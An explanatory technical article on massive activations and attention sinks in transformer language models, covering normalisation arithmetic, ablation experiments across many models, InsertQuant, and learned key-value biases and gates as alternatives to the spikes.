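One result from the 7B study seems to count against the explanation. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions beyond the first 1,024 tokens of each text, their measure of attention sinks fell from 46% to 13%, yet the largest activation rose to 38,470. If gradients at the sink drive the growth, weaker sinks should mean smaller spikes. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and the model may well have had strong sinks at the longer distances it was trained on.

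If the gradient explanation is right, massive activations help during training by damping gradients, which has nothing to do with biases. That benefit ends when training does, but the finished model may still depend on massive activations because its later layers learned their weights with them present. Determining whether they also act as biases requires examining what the later layers compute from them.

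## How does a very large value become a constant offset in attention?

Attention blocks never read a spike at its full size, because normalisation comes first. In LLaMA2-7B, a spike token's vector has two coordinates that average about 2,557 and −1,507, among 4,094 others with a typical size of 0.2. The two large values determine the divisor in RMSNorm almost by themselves:

rms(h) ≈ √((2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

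Ignoring the learned scales, this division turns 2,557 into about 55, −1,507 into about −32.5 and 0.2 into about 0.004. No coordinate can exceed √4,096 = 64 after the division, however large the spike. In an ordinary token with a root-mean-square size of 0.4, a value of 0.2 would become 0.5, which is more than 100 times larger.

If both spikes grow by 10%, the divisor also grows by 10%, so they are still 55 and −32.5 after division, and the ordinary coordinate falls from 0.0043 to 0.0039. Only a change in the ratio between the spikes would matter much. If the larger spike alone grew by 10%, the results would be 56.4 and −30.2. But the ratio hardly changes, because the two spikes rise and fall together.

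Every spike token therefore reaches the next layer as roughly the same sparse vector:

x ≈ 55 e₂₅₃₃ − 32.5 e₁₄₁₅

where eⱼ has a 1 in dimension j and zeros elsewhere. Shangwen Sun and colleagues checked this in LLaMA2-7B. The spike tokens' vectors differed before the block that creates the spike, and afterwards their cosine similarities were close to 1. LayerNorm has the same effect in Phi-2.

### The whole vector is the constant

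*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops this observation into the bias vector hypothesis, which holds that the constant is the entire normalised vector and that the very large values are only an intermediate step towards it.

When the team ran LLaMA2-7B on 64 texts, the variance of the normalised coordinates was about 0.0001 for spike tokens and about 1 for ordinary tokens. The spike-token variance stayed that low from layer 2 to layer 30, then jumped to the ordinary level at layer 31, once the model had cancelled the spike.

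Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Typical activations in the model have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 across texts. Dividing those values by 46.4 and squaring gives a variance between 0.00004 and 0.0002, which is what the team found. Any token with spikes this large would be just as stable, even if no later layer used it.

A model can also have several bias vectors. Chen and colleagues found two almost identical ones in LLaMA2-7B and three in Mistral-7B that share their largest spike but differ visibly in their smaller features. Mistral therefore has one constant for each type of spike token.

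### A fixed key

Each head multiplies the normalised vector by its key matrix W_K. With only two coordinates of any size, the result is

k_s ≈ 55 K₂₅₃₃ − 32.5 K₁₄₁₅

where Kⱼ is column j of W_K. Everything on the right is a stored weight or a near-constant number, so k_s works much like a key that the head keeps as a parameter. Shangwen Sun and colleagues accordingly describe massive activations as "implicit parameters".

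Cosine similarities in LLaMA2-7B show that heads do use this key. Chen and colleagues found that a spike token's normalised vector is almost perpendicular to an ordinary token's, with a similarity near 0, but multiplying both by W_K gives keys with a similarity of about −0.55. The queries of ordinary tokens have a similarity of about +0.50 with the spike token's key but −0.20 with other ordinary keys.

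A difference like that has a large effect after the softmax. Suppose a query's length times a key's length, divided by √d_head, is 10 for every key. The spike token then scores 5 and each ordinary token −2. With 200 ordinary tokens in the text, the spike token receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 200 e⁻²) ≈ 85%

of the attention, and each of the others less than 0.1%.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, had already described the first token's key as a bias. They found that in LLaMA3-8B this key is much shorter than other keys, so its high scores come from the small angle between it and the queries rather than from its length. In the example above, the spike token would still receive 31% of the attention if its key were half as long.

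Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when the first token has no distinctive key. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on natural text and 91% on random tokens, but none did when the text was one token repeated. In repeated text, every position attends only to copies of the same token, so every position computes the same result as the first. They all have massive activations, so the first token doesn't stand out. GPT2-XL, which adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, still had sinks in 62% of heads on repeated text.

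Which token plays this role depends on training. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved to that token.

Massive activations are apparently not the only way to get a distinctive key. Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately and so cannot produce the sparse vector derived above. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with attention sinks rose from 46% to 61%.

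### How the key survives rotary position encoding

Rotary position embeddings complicate this by rotating queries and keys. They treat the coordinates of a head in pairs. In LLaMA2-7B, each head has 64 pairs, and pair i contributes

|qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(αᵢ − Δ θᵢ), with θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/128)

to the score before scaling, where αᵢ is the angle between the two halves before rotation and Δ is the distance between the tokens. The fastest pair goes full circle about every six tokens, so a key that relied on it would attract some positions and repel others.

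Chen and colleagues found that the spike token's key relies mostly on slow pairs. Two coordinates supply about 75% of the positive part of the score, and in about 80% of heads they belong to the same pair, typically around number 55. That pair turns by only 0.00037 radians per token. Over the 512 tokens of the test texts, it turns 11 degrees, which hardly changes the cosine if the query and key start out aligned. Over LLaMA2's full context of 4,096 tokens, it turns 86 degrees, so the protection may be weaker at long distances than in these tests, unless the starting angles compensate.

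### What the head gets back

The value vector follows the same formula as the key, with columns of W_V in place of W_K, so it is nearly constant too. To see its effect, Sun and colleagues split the output of attention for token i into two parts:

outputᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ (j in C) + Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ (j not in C)

where C is the set of spike tokens. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical for every token. In four more prompts, it also looked very similar from one prompt to the next within each of the three layers they plotted. They concluded that spike tokens add an implicit bias to the attention output.

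One can rewrite the formula to show what this bias depends on. Let aᵢ be the total attention that token i gives to spike tokens, v_s their shared value vector, and mᵢ the weighted average of the other values. Then

outputᵢ = aᵢ v_s + (1 − aᵢ) mᵢ

The first term always points in the same direction, but its size depends on the query through aᵢ, the share of attention given to the sink. It is constant only if every token gives the sink the same share, so it is closer to a key-value bias than to a value bias b_v. The share aᵢ also scales down the second term, which is the contribution from ordinary tokens.

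Researchers disagree about which of the two effects matters. Sun and colleagues think the sink exists to supply aᵢ v_s. Others think v_s is close to zero and the sink exists to make 1 − aᵢ small, so that the head does almost nothing. This second account is known as the no-op account, after the programming term for an instruction with no effect. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the two as separate theories.

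### Why a head needs a way to do nothing

On the no-op account, many attention heads respond to a specific pattern that is absent around most tokens. When the pattern is absent, the head should add nothing, but the softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. If the head spreads them evenly, it adds an average of unrelated values. If it instead puts most of the weight on a token with a near-zero value vector, it adds almost nothing to the output.

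To leave only 1% of the attention for 1,000 ordinary tokens with equal scores, the sink must outscore each of them by ln(99 × 1,000) ≈ 11.5. A key that is the same in every text lets training build that gap into the weights. More dimensions per head should also help, since they leave more room to separate the sink's key from the rest. In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' experiments with 7B models, raising the head dimension from 8 to 128 increased the share of heads with sinks from 4% to 46% and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818.

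*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a clear example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the plotted example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest. The head therefore works like an if-else statement that adds almost nothing by default.

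Gu and colleagues also found that the value vector at the first token of LLaMA3-8B is much shorter than at other tokens. Chen and colleagues investigated why the value is small in LLaMA2-7B using a singular value decomposition of W_V, which ranks input directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In every layer from 2 to 30, the bias vector lies almost entirely along directions that W_V shrinks to nearly zero, while ordinary tokens spread across the full range of directions.

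If sinks form because attention weights must sum to one, removing that constraint should stop them from forming. Gu and colleagues tested this in small Llama-style models by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

| Attention weights | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| sigmoid, rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
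| sigmoid, not rescaled | 0.4% | 3.70 |

In a model with a billion parameters, unscaled sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5% and prevented massive activations, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. This favours the no-op account. A sigmoid head can output almost nothing by giving every token a weight near zero, but it has no new way to add a constant, so the sinks should have remained if their main purpose was to add one.

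Experiments with gates suggest the same. Shangwen Sun and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned factor. When the factor depended on the current token's vector, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 6%, and the largest activation fell to 186. When the factor was the same for every input, 41% of heads still had sinks. A gate that depends on the token can scale the output as 1 − aᵢ does, but it cannot supply v_s. Conversely, giving each head a learned constant to add to its output did not remove the spikes in Sun and colleagues' tests or the sinks in Gu and colleagues' tests.

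### Does doing nothing prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues offer a reason why idle heads would help a deep model. Over many layers, attention can mix the tokens' vectors until they are too similar to tell apart, which the team calls over-mixing. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input affects token j at the output, and derive an upper bound:

effect of i on j ≤ C^L · Σ (ᾱ₁ ᾱ₂ … ᾱ_L)

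The sum runs over all paths from i to j through the L layers. Each ᾱ is the attention weight on one step, summed over heads, with an extra term if the path stays at the same token. C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. If a sink reduces the weights between ordinary tokens from 0.1 to 0.01, a path with three steps between such tokens contributes one thousandth as much. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any changes to them.

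In one test, changing a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", had effects that spread much further when the beginning-of-sequence token was missing. But Gemma barely works without that token, so the effects could have spread further because the model was broken rather than because it had lost protection against mixing.

The bound also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Models with 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more when trained on longer texts.

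Shangwen Sun and colleagues' results fit the second prediction less well. Their 7B model had sinks in 42% of heads when trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, and in 46% when trained on texts of up to 4,096. They argue that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. The two findings are compatible if the effect of text length levels off early, as it seems to in Barbero and colleagues' experiments. Ignoring distant tokens also limits mixing, so the explanations may overlap.

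### A small constant can still count

The experiments with sigmoids and gates make the no-op account the better explanation of why sinks form, but the constant may still matter once a model has sinks. Sun and colleagues saw a constant offset in LLaMA2-7B, while Chen and colleagues saw a near-zero value in the same model, so differences between models can't explain why their findings differ.

The formula for outputᵢ suggests how both can be right. Suppose v_s is only a tenth as long as mᵢ, and aᵢ is 0.9. The constant term is then 0.09 times the length of mᵢ, and the content term is 0.10 times. A value vector much smaller than the others can thus make up about half of what a resting head adds. At aᵢ = 0.99, the constant term would be about ten times as long as the content term, although the head's total output would be only about a tenth of what it could add when active.

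The balance between acting as a bias and gating should therefore vary by head. A head that attends mostly to the sink for nearly every token adds almost the same small vector each time, much as a bias would. The apostrophe head in Gemma is active for some tokens and attends to the sink for others, so gating matters more there. Some heads hardly use the sink at all. Shangwen Sun and colleagues show one in which the spike token's key is no closer to the queries than ordinary keys are, even though the head receives the same normalised vector as every other head in its layer.

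A third view is that sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites an analysis that found structured, global information in them. The first token's vector in an ordinary language model cannot hold such information, because no later token affects it. Earlier tokens do affect sinks further along, such as those that form on image patches, so the view could apply to them.

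Through the offset aᵢ v_s, massive activations may also affect how the MLPs process ordinary text. Most tokens carry no spike, but each head that attends mainly to a sink adds a multiple of the same vector to each of their residual streams, where it can affect every later MLP gate. Testing whether the later layers depend on this small constant requires changing or removing it.

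## What happens when massive activations are deleted or frozen?

Researchers test whether a model relies on its massive activations by overwriting them while the model runs and measuring how much worse it predicts text. They either delete each value by setting it to 0 (zero ablation) or freeze it at its average over many texts (mean ablation).

If a gate computes z = w·x + b with a stored bias b = −1.5, setting b to zero raises z by 1.5 on every input. Setting b to its average changes nothing, because b never varies. If a massive activation acts as a bias, setting it to zero (zero ablation) should likewise damage the model, and setting it to its average (mean ablation) should not. If neither does damage, the model doesn't need the value. If mean ablation does damage, the model probably uses the way the value varies from text to text.

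The two tests can give very different results only if the average is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on the 1% of units most involved in grammatical rules. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, where units average close to zero, the losses from the two tests correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where many averages are not close to zero, the correlation was 0.54.

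*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the value used in zero ablation, is arbitrary for a model and not necessarily neutral. For the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, zero is 18 standard deviations from the average. Later layers never received such an input in training, and that alone may cause some of the damage.

### Two LLaMA models

Sun and colleagues tested both deleting and freezing massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They changed the values once, at the layer where these activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

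| Model | Change | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so the models without massive activations do about as well as chance. Results were similar on two other text collections, where perplexity was at least 4,759 after zeroing the massive activations and changed by at most 0.02 after freezing them. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations are fixed but important biases.

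Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, so deleting just any four activations does not cause the collapse. But this control changes each value by about 0.2, whereas zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by 2,557. We therefore learn little from the control about how the model would respond to an equally large change elsewhere.

Replacing the massive activations with their means was almost certain to be harmless here, whatever the later layers do with them. The two largest values rise and fall together, so normalisation already removes most of their variation before they reach the next block. The test confirms that the values are effectively constant, but the evidence that the model uses them comes from setting them to zero.

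### Seventeen models

Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on the 17 models in which they had found massive activations. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with the beginning-of-sequence token in front, ordered from the most damaged model to the least. The second column covers only biases in the linear layers. The Falcon models have none there, but their LayerNorm has a shift.

| Model | Linear biases | Gated MLP | Original | Set to zero |
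|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | no | yes | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | no | yes | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | yes | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | no | yes | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | no | yes | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no | yes | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | no | yes | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | yes | 8.05 | 102 |
| Falcon-7B | no | no | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | no | yes | 6.38 | 7.09 |
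| Falcon-2-11B | no | no | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | no | yes | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | no | yes | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | yes | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | yes | no | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | yes | no | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | yes | no | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Zeroing the massive activations makes the first six models useless. Mistral's perplexity rises to 26 million, while a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 33,000. Mistral therefore gives the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. The next three models get 10 to 25 times worse, and the other eight get at most 11% worse. Massive activations are therefore "indispensable" in about half of these models at most.

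Mean ablation left perplexity unchanged to two decimals in 16 of the models and raised it by 0.02 in Gemma-3-4B. Much of this result is automatic, because the spike on the special token never varies, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing.

The test is more informative without the special token. In that setting, freezing did some harm in two models, raising perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00 in Gemma-3-4B and from 14.35 to 14.91 in Gemma-3-12B. Both models have spikes on ordinary words, and these may vary with the text in ways that matter. The averages may also have been too crude, since Owen and colleagues used one set for the first position and another for all later positions together.

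### Do explicit biases make them dispensable?

The three models at the bottom of the table are the only ones with biases in their linear layers. This suggests, but does not prove, that a model needs its massive activations only if it lacks those biases.

Phi-4 is the clearest counterexample. Like LLaMA, it has gated MLPs, RMSNorm and no bias terms, yet zeroing its massive activations raises its perplexity by only 2.5%. Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-9B, which also have no bias terms, tolerate the deletion too, as does Falcon-2-11B. In total, five of the 14 models without linear biases tolerate it, so a model can work without both massive activations and linear biases.

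Explicit biases might still help, but GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2 also all lack gated MLPs, which all six models that collapse have. The two Falcon models have neither gates nor linear biases. One gets ten times worse and the other only 8% worse, so lacking linear biases was not enough to cause a collapse in either.

The effect of deletion also depends on how the spike forms. Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, this permanently removes nearly the whole spike. In Phi-2 and OPT, where the spike builds up gradually, it may remove only the first part. Falcon-2-11B also builds its spike in several steps.

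Massive activations compress the vectors of a text, meaning that a single direction dominates them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, which form massive activations in more than one stage, blocking one stage removed only part of this compression, while blocking every stage removed all of it.

Owen and colleagues noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm in models whose massive activations rise suddenly, stay level through the middle layers and fall suddenly at the end. But Gemma-7B, the most damaged model, doesn't have that profile, because its values spike in the last layer. The team found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm.

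Phi-2 is weak evidence for other reasons too. Its first-token spike emerges so late that most of the network runs without it. Owen and colleagues also tested Phi-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the length of its context window. That may be why its original perplexity of 64.4 is worse than that of the much smaller GPT-2, and some damage might not show in a model that already predicts badly. It is also not obvious that Phi-2's biases play this role, since Tuomi finds that the resting level of its gates comes from the reference direction and not from b.

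GPT-2 is harder to explain, at least if its spike appears as early as in the version that Owen and colleagues retrained. One possible explanation is that later heads can still find the first token after the spike is gone by using the learned position vector that GPT-2 and OPT both add to each token's embedding.

Zeroing the massive activations of Gemma-2-9B raises perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, but leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token raises it to 122.6. For Gemma-3-12B, perplexity rises from 5.49 to 5.52 when the activations are zeroed and to 14.35 when the token is left out. These models evidently depend far more on the token than on the large values on it, unless later layers rebuild those values after the deletion.

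A cleaner experiment would be to train the same model with and without b, then set the massive activations to zero in both versions. The pair of small GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained would be a good starting point.

### Offset, gain or attention target

Even when zero ablation hurts a model and mean ablation doesn't, the constant could be serving as an offset, a gain control or an attention target, because mean ablation preserves all three functions and zero ablation removes them.

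In LLaMA2-7B, for example, zeroing the spike makes the token's ordinary coordinates many times larger after normalisation, and its key and value then depend on what the token is. Any of these changes could break the model.

Much of the damage probably comes from losing the attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes a test on LLaMA3-8B that removes only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token and keeps what attention adds. The attention sinks disappear along with the massive activations.

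Models that use softmax attention in only some of their layers provide similar evidence. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that mix softmax attention with linear attention, which needs less computation and summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. In these models, the massive activations peak just before each softmax attention layer. The team also trained small models with a single softmax attention layer at different depths, and the peak moved with the layer.

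Deleting the four largest coordinates at the input of each softmax attention layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64% across six models and eleven benchmarks. Massive activations also peak before these layers, which is at least as strong evidence of their role as the drop in accuracy. Every layer in these models has an MLP, so if the activations served mainly to set MLP gates, there would be no reason for them to peak before softmax attention.

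Deleting only some of the spikes can be nearly harmless. *Mind the Spike* (2026) tests this in models that take both images and text, removing the component that triggers the spike from the MLP's input for each image token without directly editing the residual stream. On a test of whether an object is in a picture, this eliminated the image spikes in six of ten models and made them 45% to 81% rarer in the others. Accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the unmodified model's, even on degraded images. The edit isn't applied to text tokens, so any sinks among them remain available, which may be why accuracy changed so little.

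### Supplying the keys and values directly

If the spike matters because of the key and value it produces, a model should work without the spike as long as it still gets them. Chen and colleagues built a quantisation method, InsertQuant, on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Find the spike tokens in the first two layers by comparing each token's largest value with the median for the text. The first token always counts as one.
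2. Set the activations of these tokens to zero before they enter the last matrix of the MLP, so that no spike forms.
3. In each later layer, give the attention heads a stored key and value for each of these tokens. These are averages over 64 short texts.
4. After the layer that would normally cancel the spike, put a stored vector back into the residual stream, because the model would otherwise subtract a spike that isn't there.

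| Model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, InsertQuant | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, InsertQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 7.82 | 60.99% | 60.91% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 5.48 | 62.44% | 62.44% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 3.33 | 68.95% | 68.84% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 5.35 | 66.89% | 65.84% |

These results are for unquantised models. Three of the models are among those that stop working when their massive activations are only set to zero. When quantised to 4 bits, LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 5,860 with its massive activations left in place and 6.31 with InsertQuant.

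Other tokens can read a spike token only through its keys and values, so the informative result is that constants can replace these in every layer and for every text. For LLaMA2-7B, the stored vectors take up 0.95 megabytes, about the size of two keys and two values per layer, in a model of 13.5 gigabytes.

This is the best evidence so far that massive activations act as a bias, specifically a key-value bias rather than the b in Wx + b. The stored vectors amount to a key-value bias fitted after training instead of during it. However, InsertQuant still puts them at the positions where spike tokens occur, whereas a true key-value bias would be available to every token in every text.

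Freezing a whole token also has little effect on accuracy in image models. Some of these models have registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image. In the largest model that Sun and colleagues examined, the massive activations sit on one of these registers. When Sun and colleagues replaced every register with its average at every layer, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. This is a stricter test than freezing the first token of a text, which cannot attend to what follows it. A register can attend to the whole image and so could carry information about it, but accuracy apparently doesn't depend on that.

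InsertQuant restores the key and the value together, so it doesn't show whether the head needs the offset that the value adds or only a key to attend to. Inserting the stored key with a value of zero would test this. If perplexity hardly changed, the stored pair would matter mainly as a place to put attention.

### Deleting large values at every token

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a role in the MLP instead. They argue that large activations keep hidden units away from the point where they switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. For a unit with weights w and bias b, the distance from the input x to that point is

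distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If one coordinate of x is huge and w puts enough weight on it, the distance is large whatever the other coordinates are. A large b would have the same effect, so this is a version of the idea that massive activations act as biases, applied to gates.

To test it, the team set the four or six largest activations in three models to zero and attacked each model with small, carefully chosen changes to its input. The last column gives the number of switching points near a typical input.

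| Model | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Switching points nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 72% → 59% | 40% → 22% | 48 → 62 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 63% → 26% | 59% → 2% | 12 → 43 |
| Pythia-160M | 41% → 21% | 7% → 1% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

Zeroing randomly chosen activations changed little. But the values in the two language models are large at every token, so they are outlier dimensions rather than the rare spikes that Sun and colleagues deleted. Being large at every token fits their proposed role as biases, because each MLP gate receives input only from its own token. Pythia has explicit biases throughout and still loses half its accuracy when its outlier dimensions are zeroed, so explicit biases evidently don't make those dimensions dispensable.

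The explanation in terms of switching points is less well supported. The proof covers networks without attention or normalisation, in which a coordinate can grow without limit. In Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, no coordinate can exceed about 28 after normalisation, before the learned scales are applied. Deleting a dominant coordinate also makes all the others larger after normalisation, along with any disturbance in them. These larger disturbances could reach more switching points even if the deleted value had never served as an offset.

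Fahradyan and colleagues do not report a mean ablation, so it is also unclear whether these values act as constants. In a simpler network they trained to recognise handwritten digits, the large activations appeared in different positions for different digits. The activations in that network therefore carry information about the input, and freezing them at their average would destroy it.

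## Do they disappear when the model is given an explicit bias?

InsertQuant replaces the spikes of a trained model with stored keys and values. A more direct way to test whether massive activations take the place of a bias is to supply the bias before training. If they form because a model lacks some bias, a model that has it from the first step should never form them. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of bias, and whether massive activations still form depends on the kind.

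### A learned key and value in every head

Sun and colleagues gave each head a learned key k′ and value v′, which every token can attend to as if they belonged to an extra token. The weight that token i gives to this extra slot is

A′ᵢ = exp(qᵢ·k′ / √d_head) / (exp(qᵢ·k′ / √d_head) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

and the slot adds A′ᵢ v′ to the head's output. The weights on real tokens have the same enlarged denominator, so all the weights together still sum to one. The output has the same form as aᵢ v_s + (1 − aᵢ) mᵢ, the output of a head that attends to a spike token, with v′ in place of v_s. A key-value bias could therefore do everything that a spike token does for the attention of later tokens. It is also cheap. In the smallest GPT-2, it adds 18,432 parameters to about 124 million.

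The team trained small GPT-2 models with this bias and with several alternatives, for 50,000 steps in the main comparison.

| Addition to GPT-2 | Massive activations |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| a learned sink token at the start of every text | yes |
| a learned key k′ and value v′ in every head | no |
| an empty slot, with k′ and v′ both zero | yes |
| a learned score for each pair of positions | yes |
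| a learned constant v′ added to each head's output | yes |

The first three models all scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is a typical loss for a model of this size. In the model with the key-value bias, the largest activations grew gradually with depth instead of jumping. Most of the attention went to the extra slot, even in the first layer.

Adding a sink token does not eliminate massive activations. Like the key-value bias, the token is a learned constant, but it enters only at the network's input. Each later head still has to compute a key from the token's vector in the residual stream, and a massive activation makes that key distinctive. The key-value bias gives every head its own key directly.

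The empty slot fails because its score is zero for every query, so a head can rest on it only by pushing the scores of all real tokens far below zero. In the earlier example of a resting head with 1,000 ordinary tokens, each token would have to score about −11.5. With a learned k′, the query can raise the slot's score instead.

### The same remedy in a Llama-style model

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale. They first trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, and the key-value bias again made the massive activations much smaller. But throughout training, the model with the bias did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Equal loss in the original experiment therefore doesn't guarantee that the bias does no harm to performance.

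They then trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 100 billion tokens. They also tried target variance rescaling, which rescales the weights during training to control their spread. The ratios below are calculated from the other two columns.

| Change to LLaMA-1B | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| key-value bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
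| weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| both | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |

Owen and colleagues count the combination of weight rescaling and a key-value bias as a success because it brings the ratio of the largest activation to the median below 1,000. However, most of the reduction in the largest activation comes from rescaling, which by itself cuts it to a sixth of its original size. Adding the key-value bias lowers the ratio mainly by raising the median. The key-value bias alone also brings the ratio below 1,000, even though it makes the largest activation slightly larger.

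The spike may have survived because later heads still use the beginning-of-sequence token as their sink and so need its distinctive key. Attention in this model concentrated on the extra slot only from layer 3 to layer 6, then returned to that token. It is unclear why the later heads don't use the extra slot instead. The two models differ in size, normalisation, position encoding and MLP design, and any of these could matter.

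### What released models show

In GPT-OSS, the softmax of each attention head includes a learned number that acts as the score of an empty slot. Qiu and colleagues report that this removes both the attention sinks on real tokens and the massive activations, but not the outlier dimensions. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that the 20-billion-parameter version still has massive activations at the first token, and sinks there too, particularly in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the model still needs massive activations to supply a bias because the slot has no value vector.

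The disagreement matters because GPT-OSS comes close to having a learned k′ without a v′. Its key biases turn the fixed score b into one that depends on the query. Without rotary embeddings, a key bias b_k would add qᵢ·b_k / √d_head to the score of every real token but not to the slot. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of that amount gives

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b − qᵢ·b_k / √d_head) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

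where sᵢⱼ is the score without the key bias. The slot now behaves as if it had the key −b_k. Rotary embeddings make this only approximate. If Qiu and colleagues are right, a place to put attention is enough to make massive activations unnecessary. If the other paper is right, the model may also need the constant v′.

The two papers may conflict partly because they measure different things. Qiu and colleagues plot individual activations averaged over all layers, while the other paper tracks the length of the first token's whole vector. A vector can be unusually long without containing any value that meets the definition of a massive activation.

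Other evidence suggests that a learned sink only partly replaces ordinary attention sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) shifted the residual stream of GPT-OSS along one direction at layer 10. This changed the strength of the sinks in later full-attention layers for all 30 test prompts, while shifts along random directions had almost no effect. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a sink like the one in GPT-OSS and found that it became the main sink in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design does not include the learned sink.

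Qwen3-Next takes another approach, gated attention. A gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector:

gated outputᵢ = sigmoid(W_g xᵢ) ⊙ outputᵢ

Qiu and colleagues found that the largest activation in this model was only 38.5, far too small to count as massive, although dimension 1572 is still an outlier dimension. The gate may not fully explain the absence of massive activations, because most of the model's layers use linear attention instead of softmax attention.

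In their own 2-billion-parameter models, trained on 120 billion tokens, the gate had a weaker effect. It cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800 with softmax attention in every layer, and from 1,800 to 1,100 with softmax attention in one layer out of four. A model with only linear attention reached 510 without any gate. Much of the remaining 2,800 is probably in outlier dimensions, since a second gate after normalisation reduced the peak to 430.

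### A missing switch or a missing constant?

A key-value bias adds a key k′, which lets a head switch itself off depending on the query, and a value v′, which supplies a constant. The GPT-2 experiment added both, so it can't show which one made massive activations unnecessary. Experiments with gates can help separate the two effects, because a gate adds a switch but no constant.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared several gates in their 7B model. Some scale each channel (one coordinate of a head's output) separately, some scale each head's output as a whole, and some scale the output of all heads by a single number.

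| What the gate depends on | Gates for each | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| current vector | channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| current vector | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
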